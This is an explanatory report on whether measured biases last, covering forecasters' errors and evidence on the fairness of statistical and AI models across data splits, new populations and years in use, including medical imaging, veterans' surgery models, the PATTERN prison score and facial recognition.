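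In Hajdini and Kurmann's simulations, such errors often did not cancel out over 100 to 200 quarters. The explanation has mixed support from real data. With a simple two-regime model of US output growth, the researchers could explain why forecasts tended to be too high when current growth was high, but not why revisions predicted errors. A larger model of the economy passed their test more easily, but the waves of bias it implied generally differed from those in the survey.

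*Learning About the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) explains forecasters' biases by slow learning, without a sudden break. The forecasters in its model update their beliefs correctly but don't know how much of each movement in interest rates will be permanent. Short-run movements reveal little about this, so learning takes decades. The simulated forecasters start in 1951 believing that permanent changes are probably small, a reasonable view after a long history of stable rates under the gold and silver standards. Rates then rose for three decades and fell for almost four. The model reproduces the main biases in professional forecasts of interest rates, and a similar model reproduces those in official US forecasts of GDP growth.

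In a further simulation where the researchers knew the true process, forecasters were still far from the truth after 70 years. The direction of their bias depended on their initial beliefs. They underreacted to news if they had expected too little persistence and overreacted if they had expected too much. The explanation can therefore account for either bias, but this is also a weakness, because nobody recorded what forecasters believed in 1951. The researchers note that learning is quick when a series isn't very persistent or repeats a regular pattern, as the weather does.

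Frydman and Tabor argue that some changes are new and that nobody can assign probabilities to them in advance, a situation known as Knightian uncertainty. Even fully informed, rational forecasters will then make systematic errors, which will change whenever the economy or the forecasters' view of it does. *Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch* (2026), a newsletter, contrasts this explanation with the standard theories of limited information and psychological bias, which usually assume a stable process and so imply that the bias will stay the same. The unstable slopes count against those theories. But Frydman and Tabor's explanation is hard to refute, because it doesn't predict when the bias will change, in which direction or by how much.

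The four explanations have different implications for whether a bias will return:

| Explanation | Will the bias return? | Can past errors help to correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning after a hidden change | Yes, after each change, in a direction that depends on the change | Only if learning takes long enough |
| Known, recurring regimes | Yes, whenever the same regime returns | No, the forecasts already allow for a switch |
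| Slow learning about the long run | It can last for decades, but should not return once forecasters have learned | Possibly for decades |
| Unforeseeable change | New biases will appear, but they need not resemble old ones | Only until the next change |

Different forecasts may have different explanations. Slow learning fits the interest rate errors best, since forecasters overestimated rates for most of four decades. The inflation errors were shorter and changed direction, which fits either hidden or unforeseeable changes. Distinguishing between those two explanations would require many breaks, and US inflation has had only a few large ones since 1968.

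## Do fairness results carry over to new samples and new populations?

Fairness results can change when testers draw a new random sample of the same records, and they often change when a system moves to another region or hospital. Both changes can occur without any time passing. Overall accuracy carries over more reliably than fairness. One fairness criterion, equalized odds, carries over exactly under a certain assumption, but evidence from hospitals shows that the assumption can fail.

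### New samples from the same data

In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) used 2,754 mortgage applications from Boston to train and test four common types of model, with software designed to make each model select men and women at equal rates. They split the data at random into 80% for training and 20% for testing, measured the gap in selection rates on the test data, and repeated this ten times. The table shows the gaps in percentage points.

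| Model | Average gap over ten splits | Gap on one of the splits |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.08 | 6.74 |
| Decision tree | 10.61 | 12.79 |
| Random forest | 9.47 | 10.92 |
| Support vector machine | 9.01 | 8.40 |

The last column shows the split on which logistic regression had its smallest gap. A developer who ran only that split would have concluded that logistic regression was the fairest of the four models, although its average gap was about twice any other model's. Its accuracy on that split was ordinary, so the developer would have seen nothing wrong.

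Part of this variation comes from the small test sets. If a third of the applicants are women and a model approves 75% of each sex, the standard error of the gap is about 4 points in a test set of about 550 people. Noise of that size would rarely turn a gap of 20 points into one of 7, even in ten attempts. Each split also produced a newly trained model, and some of the ten logistic regressions were probably fairer than others. A pass applies only to the model tested, but developers often train a final version on all their data after testing, and that version has no test result of its own.

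In a second dataset, of 1,000 German credit applicants, logistic regression again had the largest average gap (9.22 points) and the smallest gap on its best split (0.80). The test sets had only 200 people. Under the same assumptions as before, a perfectly fair model would have an average gap of about 5 points in either direction on a test set of that size, so a single split provides little evidence about gaps this large.

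Black and colleagues found the same instability in neural networks. They also found it with a training method that enforces fairness in many overlapping subgroups. With that method, the gap for logistic regression was below 1 point on the first of five splits but averaged 9.85 points, the highest average of the four models.

### Choosing the model that passes

Developers usually test many models and keep the one with the best results, which makes the chosen model look fairer than it is.

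Suppose a developer trains 20 models, and each one selects women 8 percentage points less often than men. Each measured gap has a standard error of 4 points, and the errors are independent. The smallest of the 20 measured gaps will be about half a point on average, but the model that produced it will still have a gap of 8 points in use. If a regulator accepts any measured gap within 2 points of zero, each model has a 6% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is about 71%.

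In practice some models are fairer than others, so choosing the best-looking one helps somewhat. Suppose the true gaps average 12 points with a standard deviation of 3, and the standard error is again 4. The best-looking of 20 models will have a measured gap of about 2.7 points and a true gap of about 8.6. It is fairer than the average model, but its measured gap is less than a third of its true gap. The test exaggerates the chosen model's fairness less if the developer tests all the models on the same people, because the models then share much of the sampling error. Testing the chosen model again on fresh data would remove the exaggeration.

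Black and colleagues call this d-hacking, after p-hacking, in which researchers vary their analysis until a result becomes statistically significant. A well-meaning developer can do it by accident by not checking other splits, and a company can do it deliberately to get a good number without building a fairer model. Companies also have a legitimate reason to compare many models. Under US law, a practice that disproportionately harms a protected group can be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same business purpose.

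Courts have usually required people who allege discrimination to show that a disparity is unlikely to be due to chance. Black and colleagues argue that companies should meet a similar standard when they claim a model is fair. They recommend that developers repeat fairness tests on several splits of the data, report confidence intervals, and register their tests in advance.

Registration matters because the same model can get very different fairness scores under different evaluations. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) built 61,440 models that predict whether people on low incomes have public health insurance. They evaluated each model in 28 ways without changing its predictions. They compared racial groups separately or combined all minorities into one group, kept or dropped small groups, and used all the test data or only a part, such as the residents of Los Angeles.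 Each score was the larger of the gaps between groups in true and false positive rates, on a scale from 0 (no gap) to 1. For 94.5% of the models, the choice of evaluation changed the score by at least 0.9. One fairly typical model scored 0.638 under the researchers' standard evaluation and 0 under another.

Very small groups probably account for much of this. When the researchers compared racial groups separately, they used the largest difference between any two groups. Lum and colleagues showed that sampling noise inflates this kind of measure, and the smallest group made up about 0.01% of the training data. The study is therefore better evidence of how easily someone could manipulate this measure than of how unstable the models were for large groups.

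An evaluator can also choose which criteria to report. Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, distinguish between picking the personal attributes on which a model looks fair and picking the fairness measure. Their example of the second is the dispute over COMPAS, the reoffending score mentioned earlier. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that among defendants who didn't reoffend, Black defendants were more likely than White defendants to have received a medium or high score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both statements can be true because the recorded reoffending rates differed between the groups. Meding and Hagendorff don't accuse either side of bad faith, but a less scrupulous company could run every available test and publish only the ones it passed.

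### Equal scores, different behaviour

Models that score the same on a sound test with plenty of data can still behave differently elsewhere. In 2020 the machine-learning researcher Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called this problem underspecification. Suppose that in slides from one group of hospitals, cell shape and a tint from the staining process each identify tumours correctly 95% of the time. A model may learn to rely on either one, depending on chance in training. Both versions score 95% on held-out slides from the same hospitals. At a new hospital with a different stain, the version that uses cell shape still scores 95%, while the other may do no better than guessing.

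*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar spread on real breast cancer slides. Models that were right about 95% of the time on slides from the original hospitals had accuracies from about 50% to 95% at a hospital that had supplied no training data. The spread remained when the researchers averaged each type of model over ten training runs. Heavily altering the training images to keep models from relying on superficial features reduced the spread but didn't eliminate it.

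Test accuracy is also a weak predictor of fairness. Across the 61,440 models in Simson and colleagues' study, the correlation between accuracy and the fairness gap was only 0.19. Developers may therefore not have to give up accuracy to get a fairer model, but if they choose by accuracy alone, they leave fairness largely to chance.

### New regions and new hospitals

In a second experiment, Black and colleagues trained and tested the mortgage models on applications from Suffolk County, which includes the city of Boston, then applied them to a more rural part of greater Boston. The gap for logistic regression rose from 8.69 to 30.63 points. The model's accuracy also rose, from 82% to 92%, so a lender who monitored only accuracy would have missed the wider gap.

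The first of those gaps is imprecise. The accuracies reported for Suffolk County are all multiples of 1/127, which suggests that the test set had only about 127 applications. If so, the standard error of the gap was probably 6 points or more. An increase of 22 points is still hard to attribute to chance, but the increases of 2 to 5 points for the other three models could easily be noise.

The researchers also trained models on data from California to predict whether people earn more than $50,000, then applied them to people in Tennessee. The test samples were much larger, about 9,800 people in California and 3,400 in Tennessee, so the standard error of each change is about 2 points.

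| Model | Gap in California | Gap in Tennessee |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 3.26 | 11.48 |
| Logistic regression | 3.52 | 9.66 |
| Decision tree | 7.83 | 10.22 |
| Random forest | 8.81 | 12.74 |

The gap grew most for the two models that looked best in California, and the one with the smallest gap there ranked third in Tennessee. The gaps in these models had more room to grow than usual, because the software had adjusted the models to reduce the gap in the original data.

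Fairness gaps can shrink or grow when a model is used on a new population. The income data came from a collection that Ding, Hardt and colleagues built from US Census surveys for *Retiring Adult* (2021), with separate datasets for every state and for each year from 2014 to 2018. When they trained a model in one state and tested it in another, both accuracy and fairness could improve or worsen, and they describe the results as generally unpredictable. Changes over time were smaller, and to their surprise, fairness was more stable from year to year than accuracy, whether or not they had adjusted the models to be fair. This is encouraging evidence about short periods, but the survey questions were similar each year and the US economy was calm, so it doesn't show whether fairness would hold up through a large shock.

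Ding and colleagues had a further reason to distrust results from a single dataset. More than 300 papers on fairness had used Adult, an extract from a 1994 US survey, in which the task is also to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. About 24% of people earned that much, but only about 12% of Black people and 11% of women did. A model can therefore be right about most people in those groups by predicting a low income for everyone in them. A standard logistic regression was right for 85% of people overall, 91.4% of Black people and 92.7% of women. When the researchers moved the income threshold, the fairness gaps changed a great deal, and so did the accuracy lost by removing them.

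The most detailed evidence on new populations comes from chest X-rays. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on images from a Boston hospital to detect three conditions, such as fluid around the lungs, or the absence of any finding. They grouped patients by age, sex, race, and sex and race together, and measured how much the groups differed in their rates of the error most likely to delay treatment. They then tested the models on combined data from five other collections in the US, Spain and Vietnam.

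Methods for reducing unfairness worked well on new images from the Boston hospital, often with little loss of overall performance. To see whether this would help elsewhere, the researchers calculated the correlation between the models' fairness gaps in Boston and in the other data for each of the 16 combinations of task and patient characteristic. For fluid around the lungs and age, the correlation was 0.98, so the models that were fairest in Boston were also the fairest elsewhere. For collapsed lungs and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger ones elsewhere. Five of the 16 correlations were negative, and three more were positive but below 0.5.

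Half of the correlations were therefore at least moderately strong, and a fairness test at the original hospital was useful in those cases. But no one could tell from the Boston data alone which cases those were. A high correlation also reflects only the order of the models, so the correlation would still be perfect if all the gaps doubled at a new hospital.

Sometimes no fairness result exists for the original population. Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Representativity*, trained five image classifiers on a widely used collection of skin lesion images from Australia and Austria. The collection doesn't record skin tone, so nobody could check directly whether the classifiers worked equally well on light and dark skin. On 167 images from Bogotá with recorded skin types, all five detected a smaller share of malignant lesions in people with darker skin. This sample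 is small and wasn't drawn at random. It also can't show whether the gap already existed in the original population.

### When only the outcome rates change

Mathematics can sometimes show in advance which fairness results will carry over to a new population. Asiaee and Aryan consider a change in which an outcome, such as a disease, becomes more or less common within each group, while the mix of symptoms and test results stays the same among the group's members who have the disease and among those who don't. They prove that equalized odds carries over exactly under this change.

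A frozen model gives the same score to the same characteristics. If the sick people in a group have the same mix of characteristics as before, the same share of them will score above the threshold, so the true positive rate can't change. The same is true of healthy people and the false positive rate, so if the two groups had equal rates before, they still do.

The share of a group that the model selects does change, because it combines the two rates:

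share selected = outcome rate × true positive rate + (1 − outcome rate) × false positive rate.

Suppose the true positive rate is 0.8 and the false positive rate is 0.2 in both groups, and 30% of each group has the disease. The model selects 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38% of each group. If the disease rate in group A then rises to 50%, the model selects 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50% of that group.

| | Both groups before | Group A after | Group B after |
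|---|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Share selected | 38% | 50% | 38% |
| Share of selections that are right | 63% | 80% | 63% |

The model met all three common criteria before the change. Afterwards the same model still satisfies equalized odds, but it fails demographic parity by 12 points and predictive parity by 17. An auditor's earlier finding that the model was fair would therefore still hold only under equalized odds.

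When the outcome rate changes, the selection rate changes by that amount times the difference between the true and false positive rates. That difference is 0.6 here, so a rise of 20 percentage points in the disease rate raises the selection rate by 12 points. With a more accurate model, whose true and false positive rates are 0.95 and 0.05, the same rise would add 18 points. Demographic parity is therefore least stable for the models that best distinguish sick people from healthy people.

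Asiaee and Aryan also prove that a useful model can satisfy demographic parity both before and after such a change only if the changes in the two groups' outcome rates are in a specific proportion. When the groups have the same true and false positive rates, their outcome rates must change by the same number of percentage points. Predictive parity instead requires the odds of the outcome to change by the same factor in both groups, because the odds that a selection is right equal the odds of the outcome times the ratio of the true to the false positive rate. Real populations will rarely meet either condition exactly.

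If the assumption holds, a hospital can repair demographic parity without waiting for new outcomes. It can estimate the new disease rates from the patients' characteristics and set new thresholds for each group. In Asiaee and Aryan's simulation, this reduced the gap in selection rates from 10.6 points to 2.0 and lowered accuracy by about 2%. It also raised the gap in equalized odds, the only measure whose result had carried over, from 2.9 points to about 15.

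### Does the assumption hold?

The assumption is plausible when, for example, an infection spreads faster in one neighbourhood than in another but causes the same symptoms in both. It fails if a hospital introduces screening and begins to find milder cases, because sick patients then look different in the records. It also fails if the hospital buys a new scanner, or if a lender changes its definition of default. Asiaee and Aryan built or resampled their data to make the assumption hold, so their experiments confirm the algebra and test the repair but can't show how common such failures are.

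The assumption clearly fails for the breast cancer slides. If half of the original slide images contained tumour tissue, a model with 95% accuracy must have been right on at least 90% of the images with a tumour and at least 90% of those without. If the assumption held and these rates stayed the same at a new hospital, the model's accuracy there couldn't fall below 90%, however common tumours were. For some models it fell to about 50%. Miller and colleagues attribute the difference between the hospitals largely to staining and imaging methods, which change the images.

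In one example, Yang and colleagues trained a model on X-rays from Stanford to identify patients with no finding, so a false positive is a sick patient whom the model labels healthy. At Stanford, the false positive rates of women and men differed by 0.1 points, which was not significant. In the Boston data, the rate was 3.2 points higher for women, because the women's rate had risen by 3.9 points and the men's by only 0.8.

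This apparent contradiction of the assumption may come from the thresholds, which the researchers appear to have chosen separately for each dataset. About 10% of the Stanford images had no finding, compared with 40% in Boston, so the best thresholds probably differed. A new threshold changes error rates even when the assumption holds. The AUROC within each group would be a better test, because it doesn't depend on a threshold and must stay the same under the assumption. Yang and colleagues also found that images from the same demographic group differed significantly between the datasets. This doesn't show that the assumption fails, because a change in the share of patients who are ill would also change the mix of images.

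Equalized odds is therefore a better candidate than the other two criteria for a system that will be used where outcome rates differ, as long as patients with the same diagnosis look alike in the old and new data. The theorem applies to true error rates, so it doesn't show that a pass will hold up if it came from a small sample or from choosing the luckiest of 20 models.

### Accuracy on the line

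The strongest evidence that tests on old data are informative comes from the same study as the breast cancer slides. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from simple classical methods to large neural networks, and tested each one on held-out data from the original source and on data from a different source. When they plotted the two accuracies against each other, the points fell almost exactly on a line for many kinds of change in the data source.

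The researchers measured the fit by R², the share of the variation in new accuracy that the line explains. R² was 0.997 for 1,060 models tested on a new version of a standard set of small photographs. In a more realistic case, 162 models learned to classify satellite images taken between 2002 and 2013, and the researchers tested them on images from 2016 to 2018. R² was 0.984 for accuracy in whichever region of the world each model did worst. It was lower for wildlife photographs from cameras in new places, at 0.881 for models that had first learned from a large general image collection and 0.536 for models that had not.

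The line becomes straight only after a transformation that replaces each accuracy by the matching point z on a bell curve:

z(new accuracy) = a + b × z(old accuracy).

For example, with a = −0.5 and b = 1, models with accuracies of 80%, 90% and 95% on the old data would have accuracies of about 63%, 78% and 87% on the new data. The models keep the same ranking, but all three do worse. The old test alone can't show how much worse, because a and b can be estimated only from models already tested on the new data. Accuracy on the line therefore supports using old scores to predict which models will be better, but not assuming that the scores themselves will stay the same.

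The line is also less useful for the choices that developers usually face. A high R² is easier to reach when the models range from poor to excellent, but a developer may be choosing between several models that all score about 95%. Within that narrow range, the breast cancer slides showed differences of up to 45 points. The line also did not hold for some artificial changes, such as adding random noise to every pixel.

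Fairness gaps need not follow a line even when accuracy does. Suppose each of two groups has its own perfect line with b = 1, but a is −0.3 for the first group and −0.6 for the second. A model that is right for 90% of both groups on the old data will be right for about 84% of the first group and 75% of the second on the new data. The gap grows from zero to more than 8 points, even though the two lines predict both accuracies exactly. Fairness depends on whether the change in data affects the groups equally, which a test on the original population can't measure.

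In the X-ray study, Yang and colleagues found a high correlation between the models' overall AUROC in Boston and in the other collections for all 16 combinations of task and patient characteristic. The correlation for fairness gaps was not consistently high.

Calibration can fail even when ranking carries over perfectly. Suppose a model is calibrated in a group where 30% of people have a disease, and the rate rises to 50% in the way that Asiaee and Aryan assume. By their correction formula, 21% of the patients whom the model gives a 10% risk will have the disease, as will 50% of those given 30% and 78% of those given 60%. The AUROC and both error rates stay the same at any fixed threshold, so a hospital that rechecked only those would miss the problem. The correction adds the same amount, here 0.85, to the log-odds of every prediction in the group. A hospital can apply it if it knows the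 new disease rate, but the correction won't be enough if the relationship between symptoms and disease has also changed.

Models that pass a fairness check on error rates can be more likely to fail one on calibration. Among Yang and colleagues' models for identifying X-rays with no finding, those with smaller gaps in error rates between groups tended to have larger gaps in calibration. The correlation between the two gaps ranged from −0.45 for sex and race together to −0.85 for age.

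Yang and colleagues then compared eight rules for choosing a model when a developer has only the original hospital's data. Across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and patient characteristic, they measured how much larger the chosen model's gap was than the smallest gap available. On average, choosing the model whose internal features contained the least information about patients' age, sex or race worked better than choosing the one with the smallest gap in the original data, probably because such a model relies less on demographic shortcuts that may not work elsewhere. Haoran Zhang, one of the researchers, told Trafton in *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* that hospitals should test any outside model on their own patients. When the study appeared, the FDA did not require developers to test such models on data from another hospital.

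## What happened to measured bias after AI systems were deployed?

Some measured biases grew after testing, some shrank, and others hardly changed for years. The evidence is less direct than this suggests because the two longest records come from researchers running a model on old files, not from a model in use at the time.

### Surgery models over ten years

The longest record by sex and race comes from the veterans' surgery models. Davis and colleagues fitted the models to data from 2013, then tested them every quarter from 2014 to September 2023 on 1.57 million later operations (1.74 million in all). The study simulated deployment retrospectively, so surgeons never saw the predictions and couldn't act on a warning to prevent a complication, as they might with a model in real use.

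All three models became less accurate. In the first tests, they were more accurate for women than for men, by 12.5 percentage points for death, 9.6 for readmission and 9.0 for pneumonia. This gap widened in all three models over the decade (p < 0.01).

That doesn't mean the models served women well. Accuracy combines two kinds of correct prediction:

accuracy = complication rate × true positive rate + (1 − complication rate) × (1 − false positive rate).

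Only about 2% of patients got pneumonia, so that model's accuracy depends almost entirely on its false alarm rate. Women had fewer false alarms than men, but in the first tests the model also detected a smaller share of women's pneumonia cases. The accuracy gap widened mainly because false alarms increased faster among men.

The extra false alarms may have arisen because patients' records listed more diagnoses, although the study didn't test this. Kidney failure appeared in the records of 11.5% of patients in 2013 and 14.6% in the following decade, and high blood pressure with complications rose from 5.9% to 10.5%. A frozen model would treat the additional diagnoses as additional risk, but the readmission rate fell from 9.3% in 2013 to 7.3% in 2023. As its accuracy fell, the readmission model detected a growing share of readmissions, which is what happens when a model flags more people.

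The racial gap for readmission stayed stable because performance declined about equally for Black and White patients. For pneumonia, accuracy fell faster for Black patients and the gap grew. Black patients had started 1.3 points ahead, so if that first estimate was right, the gap must have closed before it widened in the other direction, and an auditor testing the model at that moment would have found it perfectly fair on this measure.

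The pneumonia model's calibration appeared to become more equal between the sexes, as measured by the integrated calibration index, the average distance between predicted risks and observed frequencies. The model had been slightly worse calibrated for women. The gap narrowed because calibration deteriorated for men while staying about the same for women.

In a second simulation, the researchers recalibrated each model whenever its calibration across all patients got worse. They recalibrated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

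| Gap | Without updates | With updates |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men, accuracy, readmission | Widened | Returned to near its first size |
| Women and men, accuracy, death | Widened | Widened less |
| Women and men, accuracy, pneumonia | Widened | Widened about as much |
| Black and White patients, accuracy, pneumonia | Widened | Still widened, though both groups did better |
| Black and White patients, accuracy, readmission | Stable | Stable |
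| Women and men, calibration, pneumonia | Narrowed | Stable, so larger than without updates |

(The paper's discussion credits the updates with some reduction of the pneumonia model's accuracy gap between women and men, but its statistical tests found none.)

These mixed results are not surprising, because recalibration still gives a man and a woman with the same original prediction the same new one. Men also made up 91% of the patients, so a correction fitted to all patients mostly reflects the data from men.

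The trends are more reliable than the result for any single quarter, because each quarter included only about 3,700 operations on women, with fewer than 40 deaths. The intervals for women had also been wide from the start. Davis and colleagues call the study exploratory. They tested many trends without formally correcting for multiple tests, although they used a stricter significance level of 1%.

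### Two models and an alert in hospital use

Records from models in daily use are shorter and often lack results by group. In *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) examined the stored predictions of two models running in Vanderbilt University Medical Center's records system. One, LACE+, predicts readmission. It came from hospitals in Ontario, and Vanderbilt had recalibrated it for its own patients. Its ratio of observed to expected readmissions showed no significant trend for two and a half years from January 2018. The ratio may have fallen in the last year of the study, which could mean that the model had become miscalibrated or that the hospital had got better at preventing readmissions.

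The other model, VSAIL, estimates the risk that a patient will think about or attempt suicide within 30 days. In its first year, staff would have had to screen a median of 19 flagged patients to find one such case. In February 2021 the number rose to 136. The model hadn't changed, but the hospital had begun to apply it to a much broader group of patients. Among the original group, the number was 22. The overall number alone would have suggested that the model had failed, although it was working almost as well as before for the original group.

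The change was more sudden for a sepsis model that US hospitals were using when the COVID-19 pandemic began. According to Davis and colleagues, alerts increased by 43% in the early months as patients' characteristics and symptoms changed, and the disruption led to a temporary shutdown of the model. A count of alerts can't measure bias, although this case is often cited as a failure after deployment. Alerts also rise when more patients have sepsis, even if the model's error rates stay the same. Staff may still be right to turn off a model that produces more alerts than they can handle.

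### The federal prison risk score

US federal prisons use a score called PATTERN to estimate the risk that a prisoner will be arrested again or return to federal custody within three years of release. It adds up points for items such as age, criminal record and completed courses, with separate versions for men and women and for violent reoffending. Prisoners in the lower risk groups can earn an extra five days of credit towards early transfer or release for every 30 days of approved programmes.

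When the tool launched in July 2019, the Office of Justice Programs' *First Step Act of 2018 Risk and Needs Assessment System* called its predictive performance "unbiased across racial and ethnic classifications". The evidence was that the AUROC for general reoffending was similar in every group, between 0.78 and 0.83 for men and between 0.76 and 0.81 for women. But the AUROC within a group measures only how well the scores rank its members, so it can't reveal scores that are too high for the whole group.

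US law requires a review of the First Step Act risk assessment tool every year. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) used a different test, which checked whether people with the same score reoffended equally often, whatever their race. The Office of Justice Programs published results from the same test for people released in 2018, and the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) added results for those released in 2019. The table shows each group's rate of general reoffending minus that of white people of the same sex with the same score, in percentage points. A negative number means the score overstates the group's risk relative to white people's.

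| Fiscal year of release | Black men | Hispanic men | Native American men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2015 | −0.5 | −2.1 | +13.7 | −5.8 |
| 2016 | −2.1 | −3.6 | +15.3 | −7.1 |
| 2017 | −3.0 | −3.2 | +14.1 | −6.4 |
| 2018 | −5.0 | −6.0 | +11.4 | −6.9 |
| 2019 | −6.6 | −4.3 | +12.5 | −7.9 |

For Black men, the gap was not statistically significant at first but grew in every later group, from 0.5 to 6.6 points. By a rough calculation from the published figures, that increase is more than seven standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation. In the data for the tool's earlier version, the gap for 2014–2015 was already significant, at 1.0 point. The biases for Black women and Native American men were large from the start and persisted.

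These averages also understate the bias where it matters most. Among the women released in 2014 and 2015, the gap was widest in the middle of the scale. At the score that then separated low from medium risk, about 54% of white women reoffended, compared with 44% of Black and Hispanic women.

The reviewers used the same version of the tool and the same definition of reoffending for every row, so the growing gap for Black men must reflect changes in the people released or in what happened to them afterwards. The published odds imply that about 40% of white men and 55% of Black men released in 2014 and 2015 reoffended. For those released in 2019, the rates were 43% and 50%. Most recorded reoffences are arrests, so the figures can't show whether behaviour or policing changed. The Justice Department is looking into using convictions instead.

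The pandemic is not the whole explanation, although it overlapped with the three-year follow-up of the later groups. For men released in fiscal 2018, the reviewers also did a separate count of only the first year after release, which ended by September 2019, before the pandemic. In that count, the gap between Black and white men was 6.9 points.

AUROC, the measure PATTERN passed at launch, would not have shown any of this. Between the first and last groups in the table, it went from 0.756 to 0.753 for Black men and from 0.797 to 0.799 for white men.

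This record doesn't come from real deployment either. Everyone in the table had left prison before prisons began to use PATTERN in January 2020, and the reviewers later calculated these people's scores from old files. People released in the following year will be the first whom staff scored before release, but the August 2024 review was still the latest in January 2026, according to *Federal Prisons* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

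The tool in use may also differ from the one reviewed. In November 2020 the prison service compared the risk levels staff had calculated by hand with those from a computer program that applied the same rules. The two differed for more than 20% of prisoners. A test that uses computer-calculated scores can't detect bias introduced by mistakes in the hand calculations.

### Facial recognition

The best-known case of a bias that shrank involves software that classifies a person's gender from a photograph. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The products misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. A year later, *Actionable Auditing*, by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, reported results on the same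 photographs for newer versions of these products and for products from two other companies.

| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, first audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The set included about 270 darker-skinned women, so chance can't account for drops this large. The high error rates of the two new companies suggest that the improvement came partly from public criticism, not just from general progress in the industry. However, the first three companies knew which benchmark had led to the criticism, and a second test on the same photographs can't show how well the improvement carries over to other people.

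These results also do not show that face matching became fair, because deciding whether two photographs are of the same person is a different task. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published tests of 189 matching algorithms. For many of them, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common in some demographic groups as in others. The differences were much smaller for some of the most accurate algorithms, so a result for one product is weak evidence about another.

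UK police used a biased face-matching system for years. They search the Police National Database, which holds more than 19 million custody photographs, for faces that resemble a suspect's. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested the Cognitec software behind these searches on photographs that the Metropolitan Police uses to compare demographic groups. The software misidentified Black and Asian people and women at significantly higher rates than white men, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

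The same article, based on documents seen by its reporters and the Guardian, says that the bias had been known for more than a year. Police forces had successfully argued against a measure to reduce it, because the more accurate setting produced fewer potential suspects. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only days before the test results came out, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). In this case the bias lasted because the police forces preferred the results from the less accurate setting.

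The government responded by buying different software. The Home Office said that the new algorithm had "no statistically significant bias" and would be tested further early in 2026, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. In a separate report, the National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested an Idemia algorithm, intended for a new national matching service, on the same photographs as Cognitec's, which makes the two products easier to compare. But a statistically insignificant result doesn't show that a bias is small, and a laboratory test before launch can't show how the new service will perform in police searches. The National Physical Laboratory (2026) used the photographs again to test Corsight's software for live cameras. The photographs date from 2022, so developers have had several years to learn what this test involves.

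### Why a flagged bias can disappear

Two measurements of bias are comparable only if a reader knows what changed between them.

| Comparison | System | People tested | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery models without updates, 2013 and later | Same | New patients | Same |
| Suicide-risk model, before and after February 2021 | Same | Much broader group | Same |
| Sepsis alerts, before and during the pandemic | Same | Changed | Number of alerts, not bias |
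| PATTERN, 2019 launch and 2021 review | Revised | Same years of release | AUROC, then reoffending at equal scores |
| PATTERN, releases of 2014–2015 and 2019 | Same | New releases | Same |
| Gender classifiers, 2018 and 2019 audits | New versions | Same photographs | Same |
| UK police face matching, Cognitec and Idemia | Different product | Same photographs | Same |

A later test can miss a flagged bias by chance, even when nothing in such a table changes. PATTERN's score for violent reoffending understated the risk of Black women relative to white women by 1.2 points in the 2014–2015 group, then by 2.1, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.6 points in the next four. The difference was statistically significant in the first two groups, not in the next two, and again in the last. A constant bias of about 1.3 points would explain all five results. With a standard error of around 0.75 points, a test would detect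 a bias of that size only about four times in ten. An official who read only the 2017 result might have concluded that the problem had gone away.

*A changed population* can close a gap without any change to the system. Among men whom PATTERN's general score placed in the higher risk groups, 68% of Black men and 66% of white men released in 2014 and 2015 reoffended. For releases in 2016, both figures were 66%, so the gap in predictive parity had closed. For releases in 2017, they were 67% for Black men and 69% for white men. The gap was reversing rather than settling at zero, as the racial gap in the pneumonia model's accuracy probably was too.

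The new gender classifiers are the clearest example of a *repair*, because the photographs and the measure stayed the same while the software changed. A repair may need repeating, as the six recalibrations of the readmission model show. It can also fix one problem and leave another. In 2022 the US attorney general changed the cutoffs between PATTERN's risk groups, which reduced the racial differences in who counted as high risk. But Black and white prisoners with the same score still reoffended at different rates, because the change did not affect the scores themselves.

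*A changed measure* can by itself make a bias seem to appear or disappear. PATTERN passed a bias check in 2019 that compared AUROC, then failed one two years later that compared reoffending rates at equal scores, although both covered people released in the same years. The tool had been revised in between, but the reviewers found much the same bias in the data for the earlier version. If the checks had come in the opposite order, the bias would have seemed to disappear. The pneumonia model's gap between women and men widened in accuracy but narrowed in calibration, so its developers could have made a growing gap look like a shrinking one by switching from accuracy to calibration.

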